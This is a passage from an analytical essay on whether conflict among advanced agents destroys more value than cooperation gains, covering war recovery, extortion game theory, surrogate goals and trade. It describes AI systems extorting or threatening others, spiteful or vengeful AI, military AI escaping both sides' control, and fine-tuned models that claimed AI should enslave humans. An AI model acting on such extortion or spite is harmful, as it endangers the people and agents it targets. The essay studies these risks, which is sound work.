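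Grilo replies to worries about modern weapons that weapons also improved between 1400 and 2000, and the largest death tolls were still rare. But nuclear weapons existed for only the last 55 of those years, and nobody fought a nuclear war during that time. Records from before anyone could kill everyone are weak evidence about what happens afterwards. Clare and Martin conclude that we shouldn't rule out an extinction-level war, and it seems to me that the record of human wars doesn't support a much stronger claim in either direction.

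A war can kill billions of people and still fall well short of extinction. Clare and Martin report that forecasters on Metaculus gave a 45% chance that a nuclear war with at least 1,000 detonations would kill more than 4 billion people, but on a similar question gave only a 2% chance that it would kill everyone. Few people made these forecasts, and Clare and Martin think the 45% is too high. But if deaths on that scale are anywhere near that much more likely than extinction, the long-run harm from such a war depends mainly on what the survivors do next.

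### Whether the losses last

Countries have usually recovered from even terrible wars. In *The Costs of Major Wars*, Organski and Kugler (1977) tracked the power of winners, losers and neutral countries in 32 cases. Winners and neutrals changed little. Losers fell behind at first, but the effects of defeat had faded after 15 to 20 years, a pattern they called the phoenix factor. In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, Davis and Weinstein (2002) found that the Allied bombing of Japan in the Second World War had little long-run effect on the size of Japanese cities. In a later study of 114 Japanese cities, they found that a city typically regained its population, its share of manufacturing and even its previous mix of industries.

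Recovery from war varies by place. *Demographic and Economic Consequences of Conflict* (2013), a study of the most severe wars after 1920, reports that all the countries involved regained their lost population, while economic recovery varied and was strong in the most developed countries. Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction*, a short review of research on bombing, adds that West German cities regained their populations much as Japanese cities did, but East German cities did not follow the same pattern. The Allies had bombed both halves of Germany, so the most likely explanation is that the two halves rebuilt under different systems. If so, who governed after the war affected long-run recovery more than the bombing did.

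The recoveries also depended on what the wars had spared. Davis and Weinstein think lasting advantages of location explain why Japan's cities returned to their earlier pattern. The cities also had survivors who knew how to run their industries, and they could get what they lacked from the countryside and the rest of the world. A war that ended a civilisation would remove the people and the knowledge everywhere at once, leaving nobody outside to help. The historical studies can't include such a case because they rely on figures collected by survivors.

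Output figures can also miss a change of control. Federle and colleagues use present-day borders throughout, which is sensible for comparing output over time. But it means that if a conqueror seizes a territory and gets its factories running again, the territory counts as recovered, whatever the factories now make and for whom. Similarly, if an AI system with worthless goals won a war and rebuilt everything within twelve years, output figures would show a recovery.

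*Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated*, another online essay, argues that even human extinction might not be final, because another species as capable as ours could evolve. If this takes 132 million years on average, the chance that it doesn't happen within a billion years is e^(−1000/132), or about 0.05%. The calculation assumes that such species evolve at a steady average rate, which is hard to infer from the one time it has happened. The new species would also have to create as good a future as people would have. After a war between AI systems, surviving machines could also take the resources long before any new species appeared.

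### Why losses might grow with capability

The argument that more capable agents would suffer larger losses rests partly on their weapons. In the Paraguayan War of 1864–70, more than half of Paraguay's population may have died, yet the armies of the time could not have threatened all of humanity however long they fought. Clare and Martin argue that nuclear missiles, engineered diseases and autonomous weapons have removed this limit. Advanced AI systems could presumably design worse weapons. But once weapons can destroy everything, losses can grow further only if there is more to destroy.

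Faster escalation could matter more. Clauset and colleagues studied changes in annual battle deaths within civil and interstate wars since 1946. They found that large wars became large by escalating. These wars were not unusually long and did not typically begin with intense fighting. Each further year of war brought a 10% chance that annual deaths would roughly double and a 1% chance that they would rise about tenfold or more, with falls about as likely as rises. Very large civil wars tended to become less intense, but large interstate wars did not. When they simulated interstate wars without escalation, none were as large as the largest real ones. The simulations matched real wars most closely when intensity changed twice in each simulated year instead of once.

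In a simplified version of this process, the intensity of fighting either doubles or halves at each step, with equal chances. The median stays where it started, but the average rises by a quarter each time, because (2 + 0.5)/2 = 1.25. After 10 steps the average is about 9 times the starting level, and after 20 steps about 87 times. Speed matters because AI systems that respond to each other in seconds could go through many more steps before anyone stopped them. But they might also finish the war sooner, with no more steps than in a human war. The average also can't keep growing like this once the fighting has consumed everything within reach.

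Clauset and colleagues found that wars were as likely to intensify as to wind down, even though, in theory, each battle shows the two sides more about their relative strength and should make it easier for them to agree. They suggest that part of the reason may be that the sides cannot trust each other's promises. If they are right, AI systems that are better only at judging each other's strength could still escalate.

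Human enemies sometimes limit a war by observing limits that both sides recognise, such as sparing cities or fighting only within certain borders. Goldstein argues that people and AI systems would find this harder, since AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory for people to spare in return. The argument applies less clearly to a war between two AI systems of similar design, because they would have the same kinds of things to protect.

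The last part of the argument is that advanced agents would fight over more. A standard model of contests illustrates how the waste grows with the prize. Two agents compete for a prize worth *V*, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their total effort. If A spends *x* and B spends *y*, A's expected net gain is *Vx*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*. A gains by spending more until *Vy*/(*x* + *y*)² falls to 1, and B faces the same condition with *x* and *y* swapped. Both conditions hold when each spends *V*/4, so together they use up half the prize. Doubling the prize doubles the waste, but the share wasted is still half.

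Larger stakes alone therefore don't support the asymmetry claim, because they can raise losses and gains equally. In the earlier example, if the agents control a thousand times as much, the loss from war and the forgone gain from a missed deal both grow from 40 to 40,000. Greater capability supports the claim only if it raises the losses from war faster than the gains from cooperation, for example by increasing the fraction that war destroys.

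### Why losses might stay bounded

Better technology helps defenders as well as attackers. If an attacker launches 1,000 missiles and the defence stops 90% of them, 100 get through. If the attacker later launches 10,000 and the defence stops 99%, 100 still get through. Better technology therefore increases destruction only if attacks grow by a larger factor than defences reduce the share that gets through. Nobody knows whether this will happen with advanced AI, and the answer may differ between weapons. A defence that stops 99% of missiles may save most cities, but the same rate may save nothing from self-replicating machines, because the remaining machines can multiply.

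Improved weapons can also do less unintended damage. A commenter on Clare and Martin's essay noted that a weapon with twice the accuracy needs only an eighth of the destructive force for the same effect. An agent that wants to capture a resource has good reason to use that precision, but one that mainly wants to keep the resource from a rival lacks that reason and may prefer to destroy it.

Goldstein points out that the losses from conflict shrink as the difference in power becomes extreme, as when people step on ant-hills. If one AI system could disable another's computers within an hour, it might take over the factories, mines and power stations almost intact. The contest model's result that fighting wastes half the prize depends on the rivals being equal, and a lopsided contest wastes less.

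Distance protects resources too. The nearest star beyond the Sun is more than four light years away, so no weapon launched from here could reach it in less than four years. A weapon that wrecked every machine around a star would leave the star itself intact. If the region around a star stays usable for a billion years and a war delays its settlement by a thousand years, the delay loses about a millionth of what the region could have produced. This assumes that someone who would use the region well survives to get there. Distance offers less protection against a victor who has plenty of time and no remaining rivals.

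### Destruction and capture

A quick victory may destroy very little and still decide who controls what is left. To separate these effects, let *D* be the share of future resources that the war destroys or permanently uses up. Let *w* be the value that whoever controls the rest gets from each unit, relative to the no-dealings baseline. *w* is 1 if they use the resources as well as the owners would have in that baseline, and 0 if they do nothing worthwhile with them. The share of future value lost is 1 − (1 − *D*)*w*. The following figures are invented.

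| What the war does | *D* | *w* | Share of future value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage stays local, survivors rebuild, and control passes to no one worse | 0.03 | 1 | 3% |
| Equal rivals use up half of everything in the fight | 0.50 | 1 | 50% |
| One side wins quickly, and its aims are nearly worthless | 0.03 | 0.05 | 95% |
| Nobody who could use the resources survives, and nobody replaces them | 0.03 | 0 | 100% |

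The 3% and the 95% come from wars that destroy the same amount. Most of the evidence on human wars concerns *D* and is little help in estimating *w*. War does seem to change how people govern a country. Federle and colleagues found persistent declines in media freedom, judicial independence and the fairness of elections where wars took place. These declines are much less bad than a future in which nothing worthwhile happens.

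The 95% loss applies only if the wrong side wins. Before the war, the better side might also win, so the expected loss is smaller. Suppose A and B would each control half of all resources if they had no dealings, and only A's goals have any value. The baseline is worth 60, all of it from A's half. They fight with even odds and destroy 5% of everything. On linear values, where twice the resources bring twice the good, a victory for A is worth 0.95 × 120 = 114 and a victory for B is worth nothing. The average is 57, so the expected loss is 3, or 5% of the baseline. This equals the share destroyed because A is as likely to gain B's half as to lose its own. On bounded values, the expected loss would be larger because A's second half would add less than its first.

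The loss is larger if agents with bad aims are more likely to win. If A's scruples cut its chance of winning to 30%, the expected value falls to 0.3 × 114, or about 34, and the loss rises to 43% of the baseline. The loss would be nearly total if both agents had good aims but lost control during the war to something that did not, such as military AI systems that no longer obeyed either of them. So a war that destroys little can still eliminate nearly all the expected value, but only if the victor is very likely to have much worse aims than whoever would otherwise have been in control.

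## Threats that are carried out, and harm created on purpose

In a war, most of the damage is a side effect. An army that wants a region would usually prefer to take its factories and power stations intact. A threat, however, works only if the target badly wants to avoid the harm, so the threatener looks for the harm that the target would hate most and that would take the fewest resources to inflict. If the target cares above all about preventing suffering, the obvious thing to threaten is suffering, which the cap on destruction doesn't limit. The strongest form of the asymmetry claim therefore rests more on threats than on wars.

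### A demand, a harm and a cost

The essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* starts with a simple case. Alice has a button that would destroy $10,000 of Bob's money and would cost her $500 to press. She says she will press it unless Bob sends her $1,000. Let *D* be the demand, *H* the harm to Bob, *c* the cost to Alice and *r* the probability that Bob refuses. Assume for now that Alice has bound herself to press the button if he refuses.

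1. With probability 1 − *r* Bob pays, and Alice gains *D*.
2. With probability *r* Bob refuses, and Alice loses *c*.
3. Her expected gain is therefore (1 − *r*)*D* − *rc*.
4. This is positive whenever *r* < *D*/(*D* + *c*).

With the figures above, the limit is 1,000/1,500, or two-thirds, so the threat is worth making even if Bob is somewhat more likely to refuse than to give in.

The harm *H* does not appear in Alice's condition, but it affects how likely Bob is to refuse. If he considers only this encounter, he should pay when *H* times the chance that Alice would press the button is greater than *D*. Here a 10% chance is enough. If he thought the chance was 1%, Alice would have to threaten more than $100,000 of harm to get the same $1,000. Threateners who are not fully believed therefore have a reason to threaten much greater harm.

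If Bob pays, $1,000 only changes hands, but if he refuses, $10,500 is lost. If *r* is 5%, Alice can expect to gain $925 and Bob to lose $1,450. Together they can expect to lose $525, all of it from the one case in twenty where Alice presses the button. A threat that works destroys almost nothing directly, but people who expect threats spend resources preparing for them, for instance by forming alliances or holding their wealth in forms an extortionist can't use.

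### Why anyone would end up pressing the button

If Alice and Bob each knew exactly what the other would do, Alice would never carry out a threat against Bob. He would give in if he knew she was certain to carry it out, and she wouldn't threaten him if she knew he was certain to refuse. Threats are therefore carried out only when someone makes a mistake, someone has private information, or the two sides have made conflicting commitments.

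A threatener who calculates perfectly may still carry out threats because of private information. Suppose Alice has bound herself to press the button if she isn't paid, but her targets can't verify this. Half of them think there is a 10% chance that she would press it, so they would pay up to $1,000. The other half put the chance at 40% and would pay up to $4,000. Alice can't tell which kind of target she is facing. If she demands $1,000, everyone pays. If she demands $4,000, half of them pay and she presses the button against the rest, which earns her 0.5 × 4,000 − 0.5 × 500 = $1,750 on average. The higher demand earns her $750 more, but she has to carry out half of her threats, which costs her and her targets a combined average of $5,250 per threat.

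If Alice could prove that she had bound herself to carry out her threat, all her targets would pay the $4,000, and she could demand much more without having to carry it out. Better ways of verifying commitments might therefore reduce the number of threats that are carried out but increase extortion.

Commitments clash when Alice commits to punishing a refusal and Bob commits to refusing before either learns of the other's commitment, much like the two AI successors that were each locked into demanding 60% of a resource. Some threats may also be carried out when several threateners target the same agent, each with a bigger threat than the last, because the agent can't meet all their demands. *Factors of extortion scenarios* tentatively concludes that such escalating threats wouldn't work very well, since a target who faces endless demands has more reason to refuse every one.

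### Threats among many groups

*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, places its main hope for a very good future in bargaining and trade between groups with different values. But a group that can commit to a trade can presumably also commit to producing something another group hates unless that group meets its demands. In the essay's example, Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't, so she threatens to mistreat a great many of them. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably think the world would have been better without her.

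MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that even small risks of executed threats can remove much of the expected value of such a world, partly because some bad things may take far fewer resources to produce than any good that would make up for them. Many moral views also count bads more heavily than goods. Suppose carrying out threats used 2% of all resources, and each unit used this way did as much harm as 20 units used elsewhere did good. For every 100 units of resources, threats would do 40 units of harm and the rest would do 98 units of good, so threats would cancel about two fifths of the good.

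The logic is sound, but I made up both the 2% and the 20, and a reliable conclusion would need reliable estimates of both. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that they haven't looked into threats in much depth and that public writing on the subject is "very limited". This is partly because researchers are reluctant to spread their work when learning about threats can sometimes make them more likely. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the unpublished work points to a large risk or a small one. In a summary of the essay for Forethought, MacAskill argues that the prospects for trade and compromise are good reason to put the expected value of the future comfortably above 1%, but he sets s-risks aside, which he calls "a big caveat". His judgement is therefore little help in estimating how much harm threats could do.

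The essay also describes a loss that can occur without anyone carrying out a threat. People with good values may be less willing to threaten others, so they could repeatedly give up resources without taking any in return. An agent that gives up a tenth of its remaining resources at each demand has only about 12% left after 20 demands. If Bob would have used the resources well and Alice, who threatens him, uses them for something worthless, anyone who shares Bob's values will regard nearly everything he gave up as lost.

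This loss could be very large, but the asymmetry claim doesn't cover it, because nobody has gone to war or carried out a threat. It is still a reason to work on preventing threats.

### Why altruists make good targets

A selfish agent mainly has itself and its possessions to protect, and there is a limit to how much harm can come to a single agent. If Bob instead cares about animals everywhere, Alice can attack what he values anywhere she has resources, and he can't guard every such place. If he minds each additional victim as much as the last, twice the resources let Alice do twice the harm, so it's worth threatening him on almost any scale.

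An AI system could acquire the same weakness from the people it works for. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* considers a system that controls important resources and has learned what people want. Another AI system trying to extort it might look for the most effective way to violate human preferences, such as killing people. The better the first system's goals match ours, the more a threat against those goals is a threat against us, while a threat against goals that no one else shares may matter much less to others.

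Altruists may also be reluctant to use the usual deterrent, a counterthreat. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives Bob a button too, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his. If he is certain to press it in reply, pressing hers costs Alice $2,500 in total and Bob $11,000. Her threat now pays only if the chance of refusal is below 1,000/3,500, or about 29%, down from 67%. The counterthreat therefore deters her more effectively, but if both buttons are pressed, the two of them lose $13,500 instead of the $10,500 they would lose from hers alone. An altruist who would hate to harm anyone may find it hard to make such a counterthreat believable.

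Altruists have some protection against threats when others share their values. A threat to kill large numbers of people would anger many powerful agents, who might retaliate together, and the threatener may not want those deaths either. Altruists with unusual values have fewer allies. For example, if most agents don't care whether digital minds suffer, they have little reason to punish someone who threatens to cause that suffering, unless they object to extortion in general.

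### After the target refuses

Once Bob has refused, pressing the button costs Alice $500 and gets her nothing from him. If she cares only about what happens from then on, she will not press it, and if Bob can predict this, he can ignore her threat. This objection works well when two strangers meet once and nobody else will ever hear about it, but few high-stakes disputes are like that.

Resisting extortion works much less well when other targets are watching. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* describes an extortionist with 20 targets. If one resists, carrying out the threat against that target makes the other 19 more likely to pay, so the extortionist might even want one of them to resist. In Alice's case, pressing the button costs her $500, and 19 other people could each still pay her $1,000. Pressing it is worthwhile if it raises each person's chance of paying by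 about 2.6 percentage points.

But a reputation for ruthlessness can also harm Alice, because people may stop trading with her or join forces against her. *Factors of extortion scenarios* predicts, with little confidence, that these effects would hurt the threatener in most cases. For powerful AI systems, the harm would depend largely on whether they needed anything from the agents watching.

Alice can also bind herself in advance to carry out her threat, as an AI system could by locking in a successor or changing its own goals. If the target refuses, she will carry out the threat whether or not doing so is rational at that point. The earlier decision to bind herself may still have been a good gamble.

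It is harder to show commitment to a threat that can only be carried out long after the dispute is over. For example, the threatener can't prove that it is serious by carrying out a small part of the threat now. Threats on an astronomical scale might often have this problem, since filling a large region of space with anything would take a long time.

### Whether refusing everyone would work

If Alice expects every target to refuse, she has nothing to gain from making threats. The United States has a public policy of never paying ransoms to terrorists, and the policy is easier to believe because going back on it would damage the country's credibility. In the model, Alice loses money on average if she picks her targets at random and more than two thirds of them refuse. But if pressing the button cost her $10 instead of $500, threats would be profitable until about 99% of targets refused. Technology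 that makes harm cheap would therefore make it much harder to deter threats by refusing.

It also isn't clear who would adapt to whom. Suppose Alice and Bob are programs that can read each other's code and simulate each other perfectly. Bob might be programmed to always refuse, so Alice sees this and leaves him alone. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, it is just as plausible that Alice is programmed to always carry out her threats, and Bob sees this and gives in. The essay finds no obvious solution even for this special case. On some theories of rational choice, an agent should choose the policy that would have been best before it learned whether it would be a threatener or a target. Agents that follow these theories might decide never to extort anyone, especially if they took their own decision as evidence of what others like them would do. It is unknown whether powerful AI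 systems would reason this way.

A refusal policy can reduce extortion and still increase the number of executed threats. Suppose Alice makes 100 threats, 5 targets refuse, and she carries out those 5 threats. Then everyone adopts a policy of refusing, which deters 90 of the 100 threats. Alice carries out the other 10 because every target refuses, so the harm doubles even though no one gives in. In this example, the policy reduces the harm only if it deters more than 95% of threats. The asymmetry claim concerns only the harm from executed threats, so deterring most threats may not be enough.

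Agents could instead agree to outlaw threats. Most should want to if they don't know whether they will make threats or receive them, because threats do more harm than good overall. But enforcement takes resources, and each agent would like the others to provide them. An agent that is confident it will only make threats, and never receive them, has no reason to agree. Forethought is therefore unsure whether a legal system that reliably prevented such threats would be stable and acceptable to everyone.

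Surrogate goals are meant to reduce the harm from executed threats by giving threats a harmless target. Baumann suggests an aversion to platinum spheres exactly 42.82 cm across, which hardly ever occur otherwise. The AI system that bargains for Bob would have to care about these as much as about the real harm. Alice can then threaten to make such a sphere, ideally at the same cost and with the same chance of success as before. If Bob's system refuses and she goes ahead, the loss is only her $500 instead of $10,500, though Bob still loses $1,000 whenever his system gives in. This works only if Alice believes that the system really has the new aversion, and if the change makes threats less profitable, she may punish Bob for it. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* describes another difficulty, which is that the two sides usually don't know exactly how attractive different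 threats are. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* tested the idea on language models in 101 scenarios, with burning money as the surrogate harm. Explaining the idea in a prompt worked poorly. Fine-tuning worked much better, and so did a procedure in which the model first detects a surrogate threat, then translates it into an ordinary one and responds to the translation in a separate context. However, the models could only give in or refuse, and real disputes offer many more options.

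### Harm without a demand

A surrogate goal gives no protection against an agent that wants the real harm for its own sake. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* counts such an agent as spiteful even if it wants to harm only a particular group, or only those it thinks have wronged it.

Even slight spite can lead Alice to press the button without demanding anything. Suppose she values each dollar that Bob loses at *s* dollars of her own. Pressing the button is then worth 10,000*s* − 500 to her, so she will press it if *s* is above 0.05. Weaker spite makes ordinary threats more attractive. At *s* = 0.03, pressing the button costs her only $200 on balance, so threats pay until 83% of targets refuse, compared with 67% without spite. Less spite is needed when the threatener's own loss is small relative to the harm, as it is for the threats that could do the most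 damage.

Even a spiteful agent may be open to a deal. At *s* = 0.06, Alice gains $100 from pressing the button, so Bob could pay her slightly more than that not to press it. By Elhauge's test, this would not be a contrived threat, because she would have pressed the button anyway. A policy of refusing every demand costs Bob $10,000 here, but he may not be able to tell this Alice from one who only wants his money.

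Macé and colleagues describe several ways training could make an AI system spiteful. Spite might help a system during training by convincing others that it will accept large losses in a conflict. If developers select the system that scores highest relative to the others, harming a competitor helps a system as much as raising its own score. A system might also copy spite from people, or develop it because something it learned generalises badly. For example, systems may learn to cooperate because each would punish a defector forever. If no system defects during training, the punishment never happens, so training doesn't correct its harshness.

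Human behavior offers some evidence about which forms of spite are likely. Macé and colleagues report that a general wish to harm others severely is rare in humans, but a wish to punish perceived wrongdoers is universal. People often take revenge in ways that make little sense as deterrence, and various belief systems include eternal torment for sinners. If AI systems resemble people in this respect, the greater danger may come from systems that think their victims deserve punishment.

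Removing every wish to punish from an AI system could backfire, because punishment sometimes deters aggression. Competitors might also offer worse deals to a system they know isn't spiteful. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be fairly small and think reducing spite is moderately more likely to help than to harm. They aren't confident that developers could reduce spite in a system whose goals had already gone wrong.

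The Center on Long-Term Risk has tried to study these concerns experimentally. In 2024, Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* proposed testing current models for properties that could contribute to s-risks, including spite, vengefulness, a taste for risk, and tendencies to make large threats or punish excessively. In one experiment under way at the time, researchers were training a model to act spitefully in simple versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma to see whether it also became spiteful in other settings. The agenda reported no results, and the Center has since replaced it.

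The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* focuses less on measuring such dispositions than on understanding how they arise and how to steer them. It also covers AI systems that might create suffering outside any conflict, and so gives more weight to spite, sadism and punitiveness. A persona here is roughly a set of traits that tend to occur together. The worry is that training a model to show one trait may also produce others, including malicious ones. If powerful AI systems had such traits, the outcome could, according to the agenda, be "significantly worse than destruction of all value".

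Experiments show that models can behave maliciously even when nobody has trained them to. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists a study in which researchers fine-tuned models to write insecure code. Some of the models then claimed that AI should enslave humans or gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects, with misaligned answers in up to 50% of cases. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained only to express unpopular tastes in areas such as music and architecture, and it then gave misaligned answers about 16% of the time. The Center also lists a partial remedy. If the training examples include an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, the model shows much less of it once the instruction is removed.

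These results are weak evidence about spite. The models trained on insecure code behaved inconsistently, sometimes giving good answers, which doesn't look like a stable wish to harm. A model also gives up nothing by offering malicious advice, whereas the *s* in Alice's case measures how much an agent would give up to hurt someone else. To estimate *s*, researchers would have to give models something they value and see whether the models sacrifice it to make another agent worse off.

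## How large the gains from cooperation could be

The asymmetry claim is easiest to accept if cooperation brings only ordinary efficiency gains that would improve the future by a few per cent. Economists have measured some gains of about that size and others many times larger. On some assumptions about what advanced agents want, cooperation could make their resources worth a thousand times as much to them.

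### What trade and migration add

International trade is the best-studied case. *Trade Theory with Numbers* (Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare, 2013) defines a country's gain from trade as the share of its real income that it would lose if all its foreign trade stopped, so the baseline is no dealings at all. In the paper's simplest model, the gain is 1 − λ^(1/ε), where λ is the share of the country's spending that goes to its own products and ε, the trade elasticity, measures how sharply imports fall as trading gets more expensive. With a typical ε of 5, a country that spends 80% of its money on its own products gains 1 − 0.8^(1/5), or 4.4%, which is also the average across the countries studied. The United States, which buys relatively little from abroad, gains 1.8%, and Hungary gains 8.1%.

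More detailed models give much larger gains from the same trade data. The average gain rises to 15.3% when the model has many sectors, since losing imports hurts most where a country can hardly make a substitute. It rises to between 27% and 32% when the model also includes trade in parts and materials, because cheaper parts lower the price of domestic products, some of which firms use to make other products. All these models match how much countries trade today, but their predictions differ for a world without trade, which nobody has observed in a modern economy. In some versions, the real data on parts and materials imply an infinite gain for every country, so Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare used averaged figures instead.

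Countries already enjoy most of this surplus, however, and the asymmetry claim concerns gains that agents forgo. Clemens (2011), in *Economics and Emigration*, reports that removing every remaining policy barrier to trade and investment would add no more than a few per cent to world output. "Ordinary efficiency gains" seems a fair description of that. But for removing the barriers to migration, the estimates are often between 50% and 150% of world output. Clemens checks whether such numbers are plausible with a rough calculation:

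1. One billion people in rich countries earn $30,000 a year and six billion in poor countries earn $5,000, so world output is $60 trillion.
2. A migrant from a poor country closes 60% of the gap and so gains $15,000 a year.
3. This gain shrinks as more people move, so suppose the average is $7,500.
4. If three billion people move, they gain about $23 trillion a year, or 38% of world output.

Allowing for the effects on everyone else, Clemens considers a total gain of 20–60% plausible. Price differences also suggest large gains. The costs of trading goods between countries are equivalent to a tariff of about 74%, and the prices of identical financial assets rarely differ by more than 15%. But a worker in the United States can earn more than ten times as much as a worker of the same age and schooling in Haiti, Nigeria or Egypt.

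The main doubt is how many people would move. The largest estimates require at least half the population of poor countries to leave. *Efficiency Gains from Liberalizing Labor Mobility* (2015) starts from data on how many people want to migrate, about 400 million, and puts the gain at 11.5–12.5% of world output, with a range of 7.0% to 17.9% under other assumptions. The difference in the number of migrants may explain much of the disagreement. If the gain in Clemens's calculation fell steadily from $15,000 for the first migrant to nothing for the three-billionth, the first 400 million would gain an average of about $14,000 each, or 9% of world output in total. The economist John Kennan's estimate, which the blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2014) examines, also depends on a guess about how many workers would move.

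It is also unclear how productive migrants would be in their new countries and how migration would affect everyone else. In a summary of this research, the American Economic Association notes that most of the gains would go to the migrants, and that even a modest increase in migration could harm others in both the old country and the new one. Opening borders might therefore not be a Pareto improvement unless somebody compensated the losers. *From Root Causes to Shared Gains* (Clemens 2025) now provides better evidence about the people left behind. It reports that income per head in low-income countries is 6.7% higher than it would be without emigration, mostly because skilled emigration encourages more people to train and makes businesses at home more productive.

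Even the low estimates are large compared with the damage from a typical war. If the world forgoes 12% of its output every year, it loses 60% of a year's output over five years. An average war costs about the same share, but only of the output of the country where it is fought. Catastrophic conflicts would do far more damage than an average war, but advanced agents may also have far more to gain from cooperation than people do today.

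### Compromise instead of a contest

In an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Brian Tomasik imagines a race to build the first artificial general intelligence, with the winner deciding the future. The competitors are deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who want to reduce the suffering of wild animals even if most habitats disappear. Each side has an even chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so the race has an expected value of 50 for each.

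Suppose they agree instead to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with the ones the ecologists care least about, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. They also keep some of every species and add robots and simulations that look like wildlife but can't suffer. The ecologists might find this about 60% as good as victory. Each side then gets 60 for certain instead of an expected 50, a gain of 20%. The gain is possible because the animals that matter most to the ecologists aren't the ones that account for most of the suffering. If the two sides' values were exact opposites, any gain for one would be an equal loss for the other.

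Certainty can be valuable too. For an agent whose value grows with the square root of its resources, a guaranteed half of all resources is worth about 71% as much as the whole, while a 50% chance of getting everything is worth only 50% as much. Tomasik mentions egoists who want only one immortal copy of themselves. If such an egoist had a one-in-a-million chance of winning the race, a reliable compromise would make her nearly a million times better off.

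But these gains are measured against a winner-takes-all race. In the no-dealings baseline, each agent keeps its own share, so the agent with half of everything already has its 71%, and the egoist probably already has enough resources for her copy. Much of the gain from compromise here comes from avoiding a contest, which counts as an avoided loss from conflict under the asymmetry claim.

Some agents would rather compete for everything than accept a guaranteed share. Tomasik describes one that thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. All the matter *M* in the reachable universe is worth *M*² to this agent, so an even chance of getting it is worth *M*²/2. A guaranteed half is worth only (*M*/2)², or *M*²/4. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

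Compromise on a cosmic scale would probably have to come early. A signal from the edge of our supercluster of galaxies takes about 55 million years to reach the centre, so a congress there could hold only about 10,000 rounds of talks in a trillion years. It would also be hard to check whether anyone in a distant galaxy was keeping their promises. Tomasik therefore thinks the easiest time to divide the universe is before anyone sends out the first probes. If so, much of the cosmic surplus may depend on a few early agreements, and missing one would be far worse than missing an everyday deal.

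### Moral trade

Agents can also trade over what they think is right. In 2015, the philosopher Toby Ord introduced the idea of moral trade, an exchange that leaves each side better off by its own moral views. Pelc, in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, gives the example of a vegetarian who gives up proprietary software for a year in exchange for an open-source advocate giving up meat. Neither minds the sacrifice much, and each is pleased with what the other does. Pelc points out that moral traders would be happiest if everyone already agreed with them, whereas in ordinary trade someone who loves blueberries is better off if other people prefer raspberries.

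Pelc surveyed about 4,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election about deals between political opponents. In one such deal, a Democrat and a Republican who were about to donate to opposing causes both give the money to an animal shelter instead. Large majorities were open to such trades, though people with stronger views were less willing. The main practical worry was whether the other side could be trusted, followed by discomfort with bargaining over principles. Advanced agents that can make credible commitments might solve the problem of trust, but this won't help if an agent refuses to bargain over its principles at all.

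The gains could be very large when one side is easily satisfied. In their Forethought essay on compromise, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that most people have common-sense moral views and would be content with a flourishing society in the Milky Way, while a smaller group of total utilitarians want as much wellbeing as possible. If the first group takes the Milky Way and the second takes every other galaxy within reach, each gets a future close to the best possible by its own standards.

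The size of the gain depends on what each group starts with. Suppose the majority owns 90% of the galaxies and the utilitarians own 10%. Without trade, the majority is already almost fully satisfied, while the utilitarians have a tenth of what they could have. Trade makes the utilitarians nearly ten times better off. The majority gives up galaxies it has little use for and can ask for something it wants in return, such as the utilitarians' share of the Milky Way.

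Differences in taste would give advanced agents other reasons to trade. Some may want habitable planets, while others may want beautiful regions of space. Some may also be more patient than others, or more willing to gamble on a galaxy that aliens might already have settled.

### Why two parties with linear values can at most double their value

The Milky Way deal works because one group runs out of uses for more galaxies. A group with linear values never does, because each additional galaxy is worth as much to it as the last. Suppose A and B both have linear values, each controls half of all resources, and each cares only about its own favourite use of them.

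1. If they have no dealings, each gets half of the most it could possibly get.
2. If they trade, they can devote everything to a hybrid good, which serves both sets of values at once. Let *h* be how good this is by each side's lights, as a fraction of its favourite use.
3. Each side now gets *h* instead of ½, so trade multiplies its value by 2*h*.

Since *h* is at most 1, the multiple is at most 2. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) notes that even if each side got 99.999% of what it could want from all the resources, the value it gets would only double. The gain is 20% when *h* = 0.6, as in Tomasik's example, and this trade brings no gain when *h* is 0.5 or less.

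In their Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that hybrid goods would often be much use to two linear views, because each view probably has a very specific best use of resources. Having similar concerns may even reduce the gains. If Annie and Bob both care about worship but believe in different gods, no single act of worship will satisfy both, and either could probably make a better deal with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment.

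When shares are unequal, one side can gain much more than the other. If A holds 10% and B holds 90%, A's value could grow up to tenfold, but B's could grow by at most a ninth. If we measure each side's value as a fraction of its own maximum, the two values add up to 1 before the trade and at most 2 after it, so the total can at most double. A missed deal therefore forgoes at most as much value as the two sides would lose if everything they own were destroyed.

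The limit assumes that neither side cares how the other uses its share. If A hates what B does with its half, A starts from a lower baseline and can gain by a larger factor. More parties also raise the limit. A hundred parties with equal shares could in principle each gain a hundredfold, but only if one way of using all the resources were nearly ideal by every party's values.

### A shared good worth a thousandth as much

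A moral public good is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. Once it exists, everyone who wanted it benefits, whether or not they helped provide it. Forethought argues that large groups don't need a hybrid good, because their members can give up private goods for a moral public good that all of them value a little.

In Forethought's main example, a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves or with "consensium", a stand-in for whatever everyone values, perhaps civilisations of happy people. They all have linear values, and each values a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of consensium. They care almost nothing about other people's simulations.

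1. Without a deal, each person fills their galaxy with their own simulations, which is worth 1 to them.
2. Anyone who switches to consensium alone gets only 0.001, so nobody does.
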